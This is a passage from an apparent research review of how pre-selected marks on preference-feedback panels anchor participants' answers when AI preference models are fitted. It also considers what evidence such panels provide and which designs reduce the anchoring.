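| Like | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 35% | 11% |
| Average | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The averages are identical, and both imply a g of 0.30. But in the last column, no one accepted "love" without agreeing with it. Many participants who would have chosen "indifferent" moved the mark only one step down, to "like".

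When "love" is pre-selected, the share of people who choose "like" can help distinguish unread acceptance from partial correction. Unread acceptance can only reduce that share. If more people choose "like" than on a blank panel, some of them must have corrected the mark only partway. If the share does not rise, partial correction may still have occurred, because unread acceptance can offset the increase.

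The distinction matters when correcting individual answers. In the unread case, a participant who read the panel and truthfully changed "love" to "indifferent" would get a corrected value of −0.86, close to "not into". The correction is right for the group's average but gives her a dislike she doesn't have. *Heterogeneous anchoring in dichotomous choice valuation framework* addresses this problem in contingent valuation by using a theory from psychology to separate respondents likely to anchor from the rest.

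Comparing only the participants who changed the marked level is misleading. Suppose everyone on the panel reports their own level accurately, and 20% love humor (scored 2), 30% like it (1) and 50% are indifferent (0). When "love" is marked, the people who like humor or are indifferent change it, and their average score is 0.38. When "indifferent" is marked, the people who love or like humor change it, and their average is 1.40. The defaults seem to push people away, although they had no effect. Researchers should instead count how many participants in each random group submit each level, including those who leave the mark unchanged.

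Partial corrections can also have different causes. *Starting Point Bias in Bidding Games* (1985) discusses surveys in which an interviewer raises or lowers an amount until the respondent's answer changes. Respondents may give up before reaching their true value (the "exasperation effect") or treat the starting amount as a hint about reasonable answers (the "information transfer effect"). Giving up early should matter less on the film panel, where one click can reach any level.

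### What people prefer when their answers depend on the default

The linear model assumes that the pre-selected level pulls answers in a particular way. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018, later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*) presents a method that doesn't need this assumption when there are only two possible answers.

To apply the method to humor, we can divide the answers into "love" and everything else. A random half of participants sees "love" pre-selected, and the other half sees "indifferent" pre-selected. Suppose 70% report "love" when it is the default, but only 20% when it is not.

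The 20% who chose "love" despite a different default presumably love humor, and the 30% who rejected "love" when the panel had marked it presumably do not. Because the two groups are alike on average, we can add these shares, so half of the population would give the same answer under either default. Of these consistent people, 40% (20 ÷ 50) prefer "love".

The other half would follow whichever default they saw, so their answers do not show what they prefer. The share of the whole population who love humor could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if nobody in this half does, to 70%, if everybody in it does. The experiment alone cannot narrow this range.

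The method does not identify which individuals are consistent. A participant who reads "love", thinks about it and keeps it looks exactly like one who would have kept any mark. Goldin and Reck (2018) note the same problem in their *Online Appendix* with people who actively choose the default.

If followers have the same tastes as consistent people, 40% of the population loves humor. The true share is probably lower, because people who love comedy are likely to say so whatever the panel marks. That isn't certain, since people who are more sensitive to a default may lean toward either preference. In pension data that Goldin and Reck analyzed, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan.

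A group shown a blank panel would provide the missing information. If 30% of that group chose "love", then 20% of the followers would have to love humor, because the other half of the population is at 40% and the two halves must average 30%. This calculation uses the blank panel as the reference point.

Time pressure could reveal what some of the followers prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily a default influences people without changing what they prefer, for example by making them hurry or memorize a long number. Suppose hurried participants report "love" 80% of the time when it is marked and 15% when it is not. The default's effect then rises from 50 to 65 points, so 15% of people follow it only when hurried. The share reporting "love" when it is not marked falls from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5 points, so a third of that 15% prefer "love". This assumes that hurrying makes nobody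 less likely to follow the default.

The *Online Appendix* extends the method to ordered scales by splitting the scale in two at one point at a time. A researcher could first compare "love" with everything below it, then "like" or "love" with the three lower levels, and so on. The extension requires a participant's true level to lie between the answers she would give under the two defaults.

### Do the assumptions hold for a film panel?

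Marks are easy to assign at random, but on the ordinary panel they depend on the viewer's choices. Even in a randomised experiment, the marks on early panels could influence how people treat later panels, and strange marks could make some participants quit. Researchers should check that the groups made similar choices before seeing any marks and finished the session at similar rates.

The method also assumes that nobody rejects an answer because it is the default. This assumption is less safe, because a participant may enjoy proving the model wrong about her taste. Skeptical consumers have reacted against defaults in other studies, and a few people in the joke experiment moved their ratings slightly away from the displayed ones.

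Suppose 10% of participants are defiant, reporting "love" only when the panel has marked something else. They make up half of the 20% who reported "love" against the default, and a third of the 30% who rejected "love" when it was marked. Only 30% of participants are then consistent, and a third of those prefer "love", instead of the 40% calculated earlier. If we allow for any number of defiant participants, the range for the share of the whole population that prefers "love" widens from 20–70% to 0–90%.

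Goldin and Reck looked for signs of defiance in the pension data by comparing groups by income, age, gender and ethnicity. Automatic enrollment raised participation in every group. For a film panel, a researcher could ask participants about their trust in AI before the session and compare the default's effect at different levels of trust. If a group chose "love" less often when it was marked, the assumption would be false. If every group moved toward the default, each could still include a few defiant people, so this test cannot fully confirm the assumption.

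Two more assumptions concern what the answers mean. The first is that the default does not change the preference itself, but a pre-selected "love" could remind someone of comedies she enjoyed and sincerely change her mind. The second is that people have a settled preference before they see the default, and some may not. Research listed by AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, found that uncertain survey respondents tend to accept the amounts proposed to them. If people have no settled preference, the data may show only what they will accept.

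The method also depends on people who answer consistently reporting what they really prefer. A participant in the dilemma study might choose "prioritize" for moral integrity under any default because it sounds good, and her answer would be counted as a true preference. The method can remove the influence of the default, but not a bias that affects both groups equally.

### What response times, click logs and existing data can add

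Someone who submits a panel half a second after it appears has almost certainly not read its three marks. A slower submission is harder to interpret, because she may have been considering the marks or may have been distracted. A quick submission may also reflect real agreement, since a participant with a firm opinion can quickly see that a mark is right.

Comparing the default's effect on fast and slow panels can be misleading, because changing the default takes extra clicks, so the default itself can affect how long people take. It is safer to group participants by their speed in the practice trials, before they have seen any defaults. Even then, researchers can isolate the effect of haste only by randomly assigning a time limit.

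Click logs can show that a participant moved the mark and then put it back, which suggests that she considered the alternatives. They can also show that a participant changed "love" to "like" and later to "indifferent". An absence of clicks is still ambiguous, and even someone who tries every level before returning to the pre-selected one may have chosen it because it was the default.

Wojtowicz and colleagues released their participants' data and code that can refit the models under different values for the words. Refitting requires the levels that participants submitted, so the data should include them. The software derives each mark from the choice and the pair of films, so a researcher should be able to reconstruct the marks and count how often participants overrode them without running a new experiment.

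The cutoffs between levels could provide a limited test of the default's influence. The mark changes from "like" to "love" at the 80th percentile of the differences on a dimension. A pair of films whose difference in humor is just below this cutoff is almost the same as a pair just above it in that respect, but their marks are a whole level apart. If average reports jump at the cutoff, the mark is the likely cause. This comparison uses only panels close to a cutoff, and these may be scarce because so many differences fall well inside the extreme levels. The researcher would also need enough different pairs for their other features to balance out.

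Existing simulations cannot measure how much the pre-selected marks influence answers. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' simulation of the five-step panel, participants report their true level except for occasional random slips to a neighboring one, so the marks never affect their answers. Adding participants who accept a mark without reading it, or who correct it only partway to their true level, would help check whether a planned experiment could detect either behavior.

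### How many participants would an experiment need?

For the linear model, the required sample depends on the size of the pull and the distance between the two defaults. Suppose each participant gives one answer and reports have a standard deviation of 1.2 steps. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ (g × distance)²

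The table uses the pulls measured for television shows and jokes, 0.17 and 0.35, as two plausible values for g.

| g | Defaults two steps apart | Defaults one step apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 196 per group | 782 per group |
| 0.35 | 47 per group | 185 per group |

Clipping is therefore expensive, because halving the distance between the defaults quadruples the sample.

Goldin and Reck's method needs a larger sample than the 70% and 20% figures might suggest, because its main result depends only on people who answer against the default. With 200 participants per group, the formula in the *Online Appendix* gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the estimate that 40% of consistent people prefer "love". With 73 per group, half the film study's five-step group, the margin would be about 14 points.

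Each participant who used the five-step panel in the film study gave sixty ratings, but these are not independent. If any two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, a full session with the same kind of default throughout would give about as much information as five independent answers. Randomising the default separately for each rating would make better use of the session, because each person's answers under different defaults could be compared. But a strange default on one panel could make the participant trust the next one less.

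## Do accurate predictions or participants' approval show that the preferences are valid?

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that answers from the panel mostly improved predictions of people's choices, and that people liked the resulting preference profiles. But a model can predict well with the wrong weights, and people can approve of a profile for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy.

### What the experiments found

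Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people for the experiment on moral dilemmas and 449 for the one on films, and assigned them at random to three groups. Everyone made twenty choices. One group only made choices, one also used the affirm-or-remove panel, and one also used the five-step panel.

The researchers then compared two preference models for each person. For people who had used a panel, both models used the ten named dimensions, but only one included the feedback prior. For people who had only made choices, one model used the named dimensions and the other used ten random directions in the same space of 4,096 numbers.

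The first test measured held-out accuracy. The software fitted a model to nineteen of a person's twenty choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice. The researchers picked the prior strength and other settings using four fifths of the participants, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had scored everyone.

For the other two tests, participants gave their opinions at the end of the session. They saw two bar charts of what they supposedly valued most and least, one from each model, and judged which was more accurate. They then saw two predicted choices, one from each model, and rated the accuracy of each on a six-point scale. The software preferentially selected pairs on which the models disagreed.

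In the table, accuracy gains are in percentage points, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. Positive ratings favor the model with named dimensions in the first row of each experiment and the model with feedback in the other rows.

| Group | People | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preferred summary | Rated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | +7.3 | not tested | +1.46 |
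| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five steps | 151 | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | +4.6 | not tested | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, five steps | 146 | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

One choice in twenty is five percentage points, so the largest gain from feedback, 4.5 points, is a little less than one extra correct prediction per person. The gains from the five-step panel are about half a prediction per person. The published effect sizes imply 95% ranges of roughly 2.6 to 6.4 points for the largest gain and, for the five-step panel, 0.1 to 4.5 points on dilemmas and 0.8 to 4.4 points on films.

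The gains were smaller at the settings the software used during the sessions. Wojtowicz and colleagues later concluded that the prior had been too strong at those settings. The bar charts and predictions that participants rated came from the same settings, so participants were judging a version of the method that predicted films only slightly better than the baseline.

The most convincing results come from people who only made choices. They never saw a panel, so defaults cannot explain the gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named dimensions with the ten directions along which the options vary most, a standard way to summarize complex data. The named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. This is good evidence that the language model found qualities related to what people choose, but it doesn't show whether the panel measures how much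 each person values them.

### Where the accuracy gain could have come from

The baseline in the panel groups had no feedback prior, so a gain over it combines the effect of the unedited marks with the effect of participants' edits.

Untouched marks could plausibly improve predictions, because a prior built from them resembles a crude, heavily penalized fit to the participant's own choices. Heavy penalties often help when there is little data, and nineteen choices are very little data for ten weights. A result Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that if someone picks at random between options that differ in no special pattern, there is a 59% chance that some set of ten weights fits all nineteen choices perfectly. A fit that flexible picks up chance patterns, so almost any sensible constraint may help.

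The tuned settings make this concern more serious. On dilemmas, tuning almost always selected a very light general penalty (λ = 0.001) and a prior strength (μ) between 0.01 and 1. The two penalties add up, so if the baseline had the same general penalty, the model with feedback was restrained at least eleven times as strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues' description suggests that the general penalty was the same, but they do not say so explicitly.

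Their appendix also reports that, with λ fixed at 0.01, the best gain they could find for the affirm-or-remove panel on dilemmas was 2.5 points. They call such figures upper bounds because they picked the best setting using the same people they scored. Yet the headline gain for that group is higher, at 4.5 points. The obvious difference is that the headline result used a lighter penalty, which may have increased the gain partly by making the baseline worse.

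Four comparisons would help separate these influences.

| Replace the feedback prior with | New participants needed? | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A prior built from the untouched defaults | No | How much the participants' edits add |
| An equally strong pull toward zero | No | Whether any restraint would work as well |
| A prior built from other participants' average answers | No | Whether the panel captures individual taste or what most people like |
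| A prior built from answers on a blank panel | Yes | Whether pre-selecting levels helps or harms |

The third comparison matters most for dilemmas, where people may largely agree. If nearly everyone favors the more honest action, a prior that assumes every participant values moral integrity will predict well even though it contains no information about the individual.

Counting overrides in the released data would also narrow the possible explanations for the gain. If participants changed only 5% of the marks, the actual prior would be almost the same as one built from untouched defaults, so their edits could explain little of the gain.

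### Was the held-out choice really held out?

Each prediction is supposed to concern a choice that the model has not used. The panel makes this harder to guarantee because its marks depend on the choice. If the software predicts someone's eighth choice with a prior that includes her eighth panel, the prior already contains some information about that choice.

Suppose a participant picks films at random and accepts every mark. Humor appears on six panels, always at an extreme level, and the software predicts each of those six choices from her average humor mark. If it leaves out the panel for the choice it is predicting, it will be right half the time, as it should be for random choices. Including that panel raises its accuracy to 66%, counting ties as half, only because the panel reveals the choice.

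Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say whether they rebuilt the prior without the held-out panel. The same question applies to their finding that feedback helps most when the model is fitted to only a few choices, because a model fitted to three choices would have a large advantage if its prior drew on all twenty panels. The released analysis code should resolve this question for both analyses.

The results suggest that any leak was small. A stronger prior would give leaked answers more influence and so make the gains look larger. On films, however, the gains almost disappeared at the stronger live setting. But the gains are small too, and even a minor leak could add half a correct prediction per person.

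### What the simulations can show

Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated both experiments with fifty artificial participants per group. These participants had only a few strong preferences, and the preference model's formula determined the probability that they chose each option.

The simulated participants' panel answers followed their true tastes except for a 10% chance of error on each mark, so the simulations show how the method performs when people are almost perfectly honest and never anchored.

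The paper compares some simulated gains with the tuned results for real people, although the simulations used the live settings. The next table compares gains at the same settings.

| Panel | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, five steps | +5.7 | +1.1 |
| Films, affirm or remove | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Films, five steps | +1.2 | +0.5 |

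Real participants' answers helped less in all four cases, as we would expect if the marks distorted those answers. But other causes would produce the same pattern. Real people have mild preferences, use words like "value" inconsistently, and care about qualities outside the ten dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may systematically over- or under-report certain dimensions. Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance, since each group had only fifty artificial participants.

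The simulated film participants reported their true tastes about nine times out of ten, yet their answers raised held-out accuracy by only 1.2 points, to 63.9% on the five-step panel. Since nearly perfect feedback barely improved accuracy, the small gains among real film viewers can't show whether their answers were good or poor.

### Good predictions from the wrong weights

A viewer might always pick the film with more action and not care about visual spectacle. If the film with more action is also the more spectacular one in nine pairs out of ten, a model that gives all its weight to spectacle will correctly predict 90% of her choices, but its summary will wrongly describe her as someone who loves spectacle. The error would become apparent if she started choosing from films where the two qualities rarely occur together.

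A valid answer can also barely improve the predictions. For example, a viewer may truly value historical authenticity, and say so on the panel, but see few pairs that differ much in it.

The choices may also measure something other than lasting tastes or values. Participants in the film experiment picked what they would rather watch "right now", so a tired viewer who usually loves serious drama might choose comedies all session. The dilemma experiment asked which action was "more ethical or understandable", and someone may find an action understandable without wanting to act that way. If the panel's answers describe lasting tastes or values and the choices reflect a mood or a judgment about other people, the answers could be accurate about a person and still predict her choices badly.

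The panel may also change the choices. After reading that she loves emotional depth, a participant may look for it in the next pair. Her later choices would then match the marks, and the model would predict them better, although the marks had created the pattern. Wojtowicz and colleagues could partly check this without new data, because they assigned participants to groups at random. They could compare how accurately the model without feedback predicts the choices of people who saw panels and of people who only made choices. If it is clearly more accurate for people who saw panels, the panels probably made their choices more consistent with the named dimensions.

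### Why people may approve of a summary

Participants preferred the summary with feedback in all four panel groups, including the film group with the affirm-or-remove panel, where feedback did not improve accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out this mismatch between preference and accuracy.

The most favorable explanation is that participants know things about their tastes that twenty choices cannot reveal. A viewer who recognizes herself in the chart may be right even if the chart predicts nothing new. The comparison is also strong in one respect, because people rated two charts of themselves against each other, and a general tendency to find such charts convincing should help both equally.

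However, one chart was more familiar than the other because the live settings pulled it strongly toward the levels the participant had just submitted. She may have preferred it because it repeated what the panel had displayed sixty times in the past few minutes, and it would look familiar even if she had accepted those levels without agreeing with them. A good test would be to show people a chart built only from untouched defaults. If they like it as much as the one with their edits, their approval doesn't depend on having corrected anything.

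Research on choice blindness shows that people often accept an answer they never gave. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had been handed, such as a feature that their original choice lacked.

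The effect extends to moral opinions, which are closer to the dilemma experiment. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them. When participants read their answers aloud, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals. They often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

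False feedback can also change later attitudes. In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their attitudes, and that a shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had explained the answer they supposedly gave. The film panel does not ask for reasons, which may limit this effect, but a participant who silently looks for films that fit the mark is doing something similar.

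We cannot apply the detection rates from these experiments to the feedback panel, because the experiments used deception, whereas the panel's participants can see every mark and know that a model proposed it. The experiments still show that sincere endorsement, even with detailed reasons, is weak evidence that an answer was originally the person's own.

People also readily accept general descriptions of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which he had put together largely from an astrology book but presented as the result of a test they had taken. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Later studies found that people accept favorable descriptions more readily than unfavorable ones.

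"You value moral integrity" would fit well in Forer's sketch. Participants in the dilemma experiment could keep such statements and remove unflattering ones, so the summary with feedback may have flattered them more. But flattery is unlikely to be the main explanation for the overall result, because the preference for the feedback summary was about twice as strong for films, where people have less reason to want flattery. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put film tastes into words.

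The rated predictions have a different weakness, which is that participants saw the model's predicted choice highlighted and rated it without first choosing for themselves. This could make any prediction look better, but it should help both models, so it is unlikely to create a difference between them. Asking participants to choose first would reduce this bias. Each participant also rated only one prediction from each model.

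### Is there a preference to measure?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a participant values humor to some definite degree, which a good panel would measure. On this view, a preference is like body temperature, which has a true value even if the thermometer is faulty. The weights are then valid if they match the participant's true preference, and a default causes an error whenever it moves the answer away from that preference.

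Many psychologists think that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Paul Slovic summarized the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a well-known example, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many choose the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second, because they focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the amount when setting a price. If a preference existed before either question, the two methods should rank the bets in the same order.

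The film panel also combines two methods, since participants choose between films and then rate qualities. A viewer might keep picking comedies but sincerely mark "indifferent" for humor. If her preference is fixed, one of these answers is misleading. If she constructs it each time she is asked, both may be honest answers to different questions, and the feedback prior averages two things that may not agree.

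Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that people can answer consistently even when their preferences are constructed during elicitation. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar products. An arbitrary number set the level, and the students kept their other answers in line with it. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

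Effects were weaker in later attempts to repeat such results. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment on payment for listening to unpleasant sounds, from the same paper, and reported a much smaller effect. The size of the influence is therefore uncertain, but orderly answers can still develop from an arbitrary start. If a participant learns what "love" means from the early marks, her later answers may be consistent and predictable without showing that she held those preferences before the session.

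In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. They place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what someone prefers, to genuine preferences. They argue that researchers should find out where responses fall on this spectrum before combining them.

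In two datasets, annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on whose answers count, but the remaining answers aren't necessarily right, since consistent people may also differ from inconsistent ones in their opinions. A consistency filter has an added problem in a feedback panel, because someone who accepts the same flattering mark every time may look very consistent.

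If preferences are partly constructed, we cannot judge a panel only by whether it recovers an earlier preference. We can ask whether an answer stays the same a week later or under a different default, and whether the person stands by it after learning how the software chose the mark. A preference for humor that reverses when the default reverses fails even this weaker standard. Some influence may be welcome, for example if a mark reminds a viewer of a quality she had forgotten to consider. We cannot distinguish such welcome influence from a preference that just follows the default by looking at accuracy within one session or approval at the end of it.

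### Shaping answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed how people answer so that the answers would fit a model's assumptions. Researchers usually respond to a mismatch between the two by improving the model.

Their participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins or reaching its destination. Learning algorithms commonly assume that people prefer the path that earns more points (its partial return). An alternative is to assume that people prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. For example, one path might pick up a coin but lead away from the destination, while another heads straight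 for the destination without arriving. The first may have earned more points so far, even though the second reflects better decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to steer people toward one rule or the other. They displayed each path's score under the rule, trained people to apply it, or reworded the question. For example, they changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the points rule. The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule in the control group and after the intervention.

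| Intervention | Points rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The first row is the most relevant to a feedback panel. Nobody told these participants to use the displayed score, but displaying it raised the share of their answers that matched the rule by about 20 to 27 percentage points. Each group had about forty people. The other experiments had only nine or ten per group, so their results are less certain. The displayed scores were correct and described the paths, whereas the panel's marks are guesses about the person.

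This approach is reasonable because the researchers had taught everyone the points system, so they knew what participants were supposed to value. They tried to change how people turned those values into answers without changing the values. They could then check whether an algorithm that learned from the answers recovered the points system well enough to guide the vehicle almost perfectly.

The steered answers usually led to better learning, but how closely answers matched a rule did not always predict how well the algorithm learned from them. Training people in the points rule made their answers match it much more often, yet the algorithm learned poorly from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this at least partly to having too few comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. Adding fifty artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. When people trained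 in the regret rule moved to a different task, their answers matched the rule no better than the control group's, but the algorithm learned more from them.

Conformity therefore isn't the same as accuracy, even when the right answer is known. Film tastes can't be checked against a right answer. A panel could persuade everyone to submit the levels that the software infers from their choices. The two sources of data would then agree almost perfectly, but the agreement would contain no new information about taste.

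An essay on AI training published by the Data Science Institute (2025) criticizes a related practice, in which developers tell annotators what their preferences should mean, using words such as "helpful" and "harmless", and then fit a model that adds the developers' own assumptions. The result may preserve neither the annotators' original preferences nor the preferences they formed under the instructions. The objection is weaker when instructions only explain the response scale. Telling film viewers whether "love" describes their general taste or the choice they just made would help them report the same preference more clearly, whereas marking "love" for them also supplies an answer.

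Researchers could test the panel against known tastes by asking participants to choose films for an invented viewer who, for instance, loves suspense and is indifferent to humor. They could then check whether the panel recovers those tastes with and without marks, and measure any pull toward the marks as error. But participants would know the viewer's tastes from a written description, which few people have of their own tastes. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate how much the marks influence people who are working out what they like as they answer.

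## Which designs weaken the influence of the default, and what do they cost?

A designer can weaken the default's influence by changing what the panel shows or how the algorithm counts the answers. Most changes to the panel make participants answer more themselves, so we should first ask how much work the default saves.

If a viewer cares about two or three of the ten qualities, as the simulated participants did, and all ten appear equally often, about 15 of her 60 marks will concern qualities she cares about. The other 45 should be "indifferent". The table shows the estimated number of clicks she needs to answer accurately, not counting the button that submits each panel.

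| Panel | Clicks for an attentive viewer | What a viewer who doesn't read can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's level marked | 45 or more | Submit the model's inferences as her own |
| "Indifferent" marked | About 15 | Submit no preferences |
| Blank, answer required | 60 | Click anything |
| Model's level highlighted, click required to confirm it | 60 | Click whatever the panel highlights |
| Blank first, model's level afterwards | 60, plus any revisions | Click anything, then ignore the model's level |

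The film panel's defaults save a respondent who corrects them at most a quarter of the clicks, because the defaults are almost never set to "indifferent". A respondent who doesn't correct them saves many more clicks, but her answers then contain little new information.

### Starting blank or neutral

A blank panel has no pre-selected level to accept and gives no hint about the right answer. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults and concluded that requiring an active choice can reduce the harm to people whom a default suits badly and the threat to their autonomy. Choosing takes more work, and some participants may quit or click at random. Random clicks add noise, but they don't repeat what the model inferred from the choices, as pre-selected levels accepted without reading do.

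We don't know how many people would quit if the panel started blank. In the film experiment, 152 people completed the version without panels and 146 completed the five-step version. If similar numbers started each version, few people quit because of the panels, but a blank panel takes more work than the one they saw.

Marking "indifferent" everywhere has smaller drawbacks, and the film panel's algorithm could remove much of the resulting bias. If the mark pulls every answer 30% of the way toward zero, all ten averages shrink by 30%. Rescaling corrects this uniform shrinkage but not the uneven distortion that the model's own marks cause.

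The correction works only if the default influences the rating of every quality equally. A viewer may bother to change "indifferent" to "love" but not to "like", in which case her mild tastes disappear and her strong ones look even more dominant. If she changes nothing, the prior has zero length and cannot be rescaled, so the software should treat her as having given no feedback.

In slider experiments by Liu and Conrad, the starting position had no consistent effect on five-point scales, which is encouraging for a neutral start. But a neutral start doesn't show respondents the level the model inferred, and printing that level beside the scale could restore some of the default's influence.

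### Asking first

Another solution is to collect the person's answer on a blank panel and show the model's level afterwards. The model's level then doesn't influence the first answer, and the person can still learn from the model or correct it.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this order at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short sentences in eleven languages and judged what each revealed about its speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. They saw a language model's labels only after making their own judgments. Gao and colleagues chose this order to avoid anchoring but did not compare it with another, so their project shows that the order is practical but does not measure how much bias it prevents.

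Their data also show why it can be worth showing people the model's output. Annotators who worked through large batches without help rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most labels they missed many of the sentences that deserved it, often about half. This figure exaggerates how much people usually miss, because the researchers chose sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed. A film viewer could similarly overlook a quality that she would recognize as important once she saw it in the model's output.

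Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before following advice, including asking for their own decision first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

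| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced reliance on bad advice but didn't eliminate it, and they didn't improve accuracy across all meals. Their results did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking first over a delay. Participants found these designs more complex. With the designs they liked and trusted more, they tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

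Waiting 30 seconds before each of twenty film panels would add ten minutes to a session that takes about ten. Letting people request the model's level would add almost no time, but those who request it may be the ones least sure of their tastes, and its influence would then be concentrated among them.

Asking first is weaker when the same qualities recur. If a viewer answers a blank question about humor and then sees the model's level, "love", she may remember it when humor appears again two panels later, so only her first answer about humor is fully independent of the model. A better version would leave all twenty panels blank and show the model's level for each quality once, at the end. She could then revise ten levels instead of sixty, and the software could store both her original and revised answers.

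### Making it easier to disagree

Requiring a click to confirm a pre-selected mark makes keeping it take as much effort as changing it. It also lets the software distinguish confirmed marks from untouched ones. But a person in a hurry can still click whatever the panel highlights, and the highlight still looks like advice. In Greenbook's survey study, answers depended on the slider's starting position even though everyone had to move the handle. A confirming click should therefore help most when people keep the default to save effort, and least when they anchor on it.

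A design can also make it easier to disagree with the default. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to say whether a figure was wrong. The other half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they made fewer corrections and missed more errors.

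The extra step also had a benefit, because it led people to reject fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics. Making corrections easier therefore doesn't guarantee better data. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

On the affirm-or-remove panel, people can already reject a statement with one click, but the software records every rejection as zero. Three separate buttons would record more:

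- "Wrong" would rule out the marked level without claiming that the person is indifferent.
- "The opposite" would reverse the sign. The viewer who strongly dislikes comedy, but had picked the funnier film four times out of six, could then report her dislike on every panel.
- "Not sure" would record that she has no answer, which the algorithm should treat as missing.

An "I don't know" button helps only if the algorithm can use the answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022) lists nine methods for optimizing a system from people's feedback. Only one could represent indifference between options, and none could represent a preference that someone had not yet formed. All six interfaces in the paper's experiment offered "I don't know", so comparing them doesn't show what the button adds. Its likely drawback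 is that some people will use it to avoid thinking.

### Showing uncertainty

Highlighting a single level suggests more certainty than one choice can justify. Suppose a quarter of viewers have a weight of 1 on humor, a quarter have a weight of −1, and half are indifferent. A viewer picks a film that is 1.5 units funnier than its rival and otherwise identical. The film panel would mark "love", but the preference model's formula gives a 41% chance that she likes humor, a 50% chance that she is indifferent and a 9% chance that she dislikes it.

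The panel could shade all of these levels in proportion to their probability and select none. Participants would no longer have one number to start from, and they would see that the model's prediction is uncertain. But they would have more to read on each panel. The shading would also still suggest an answer, and people might pick the darkest level.

The evidence that stating uncertainty helps is weak. One version of the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the version with only an explanation. In the sitcom experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, calling a prediction tentative seemed to reduce its influence, but the reduction could have been due to chance. Neither experiment displayed several candidate answers, so neither tests the shaded panel directly.

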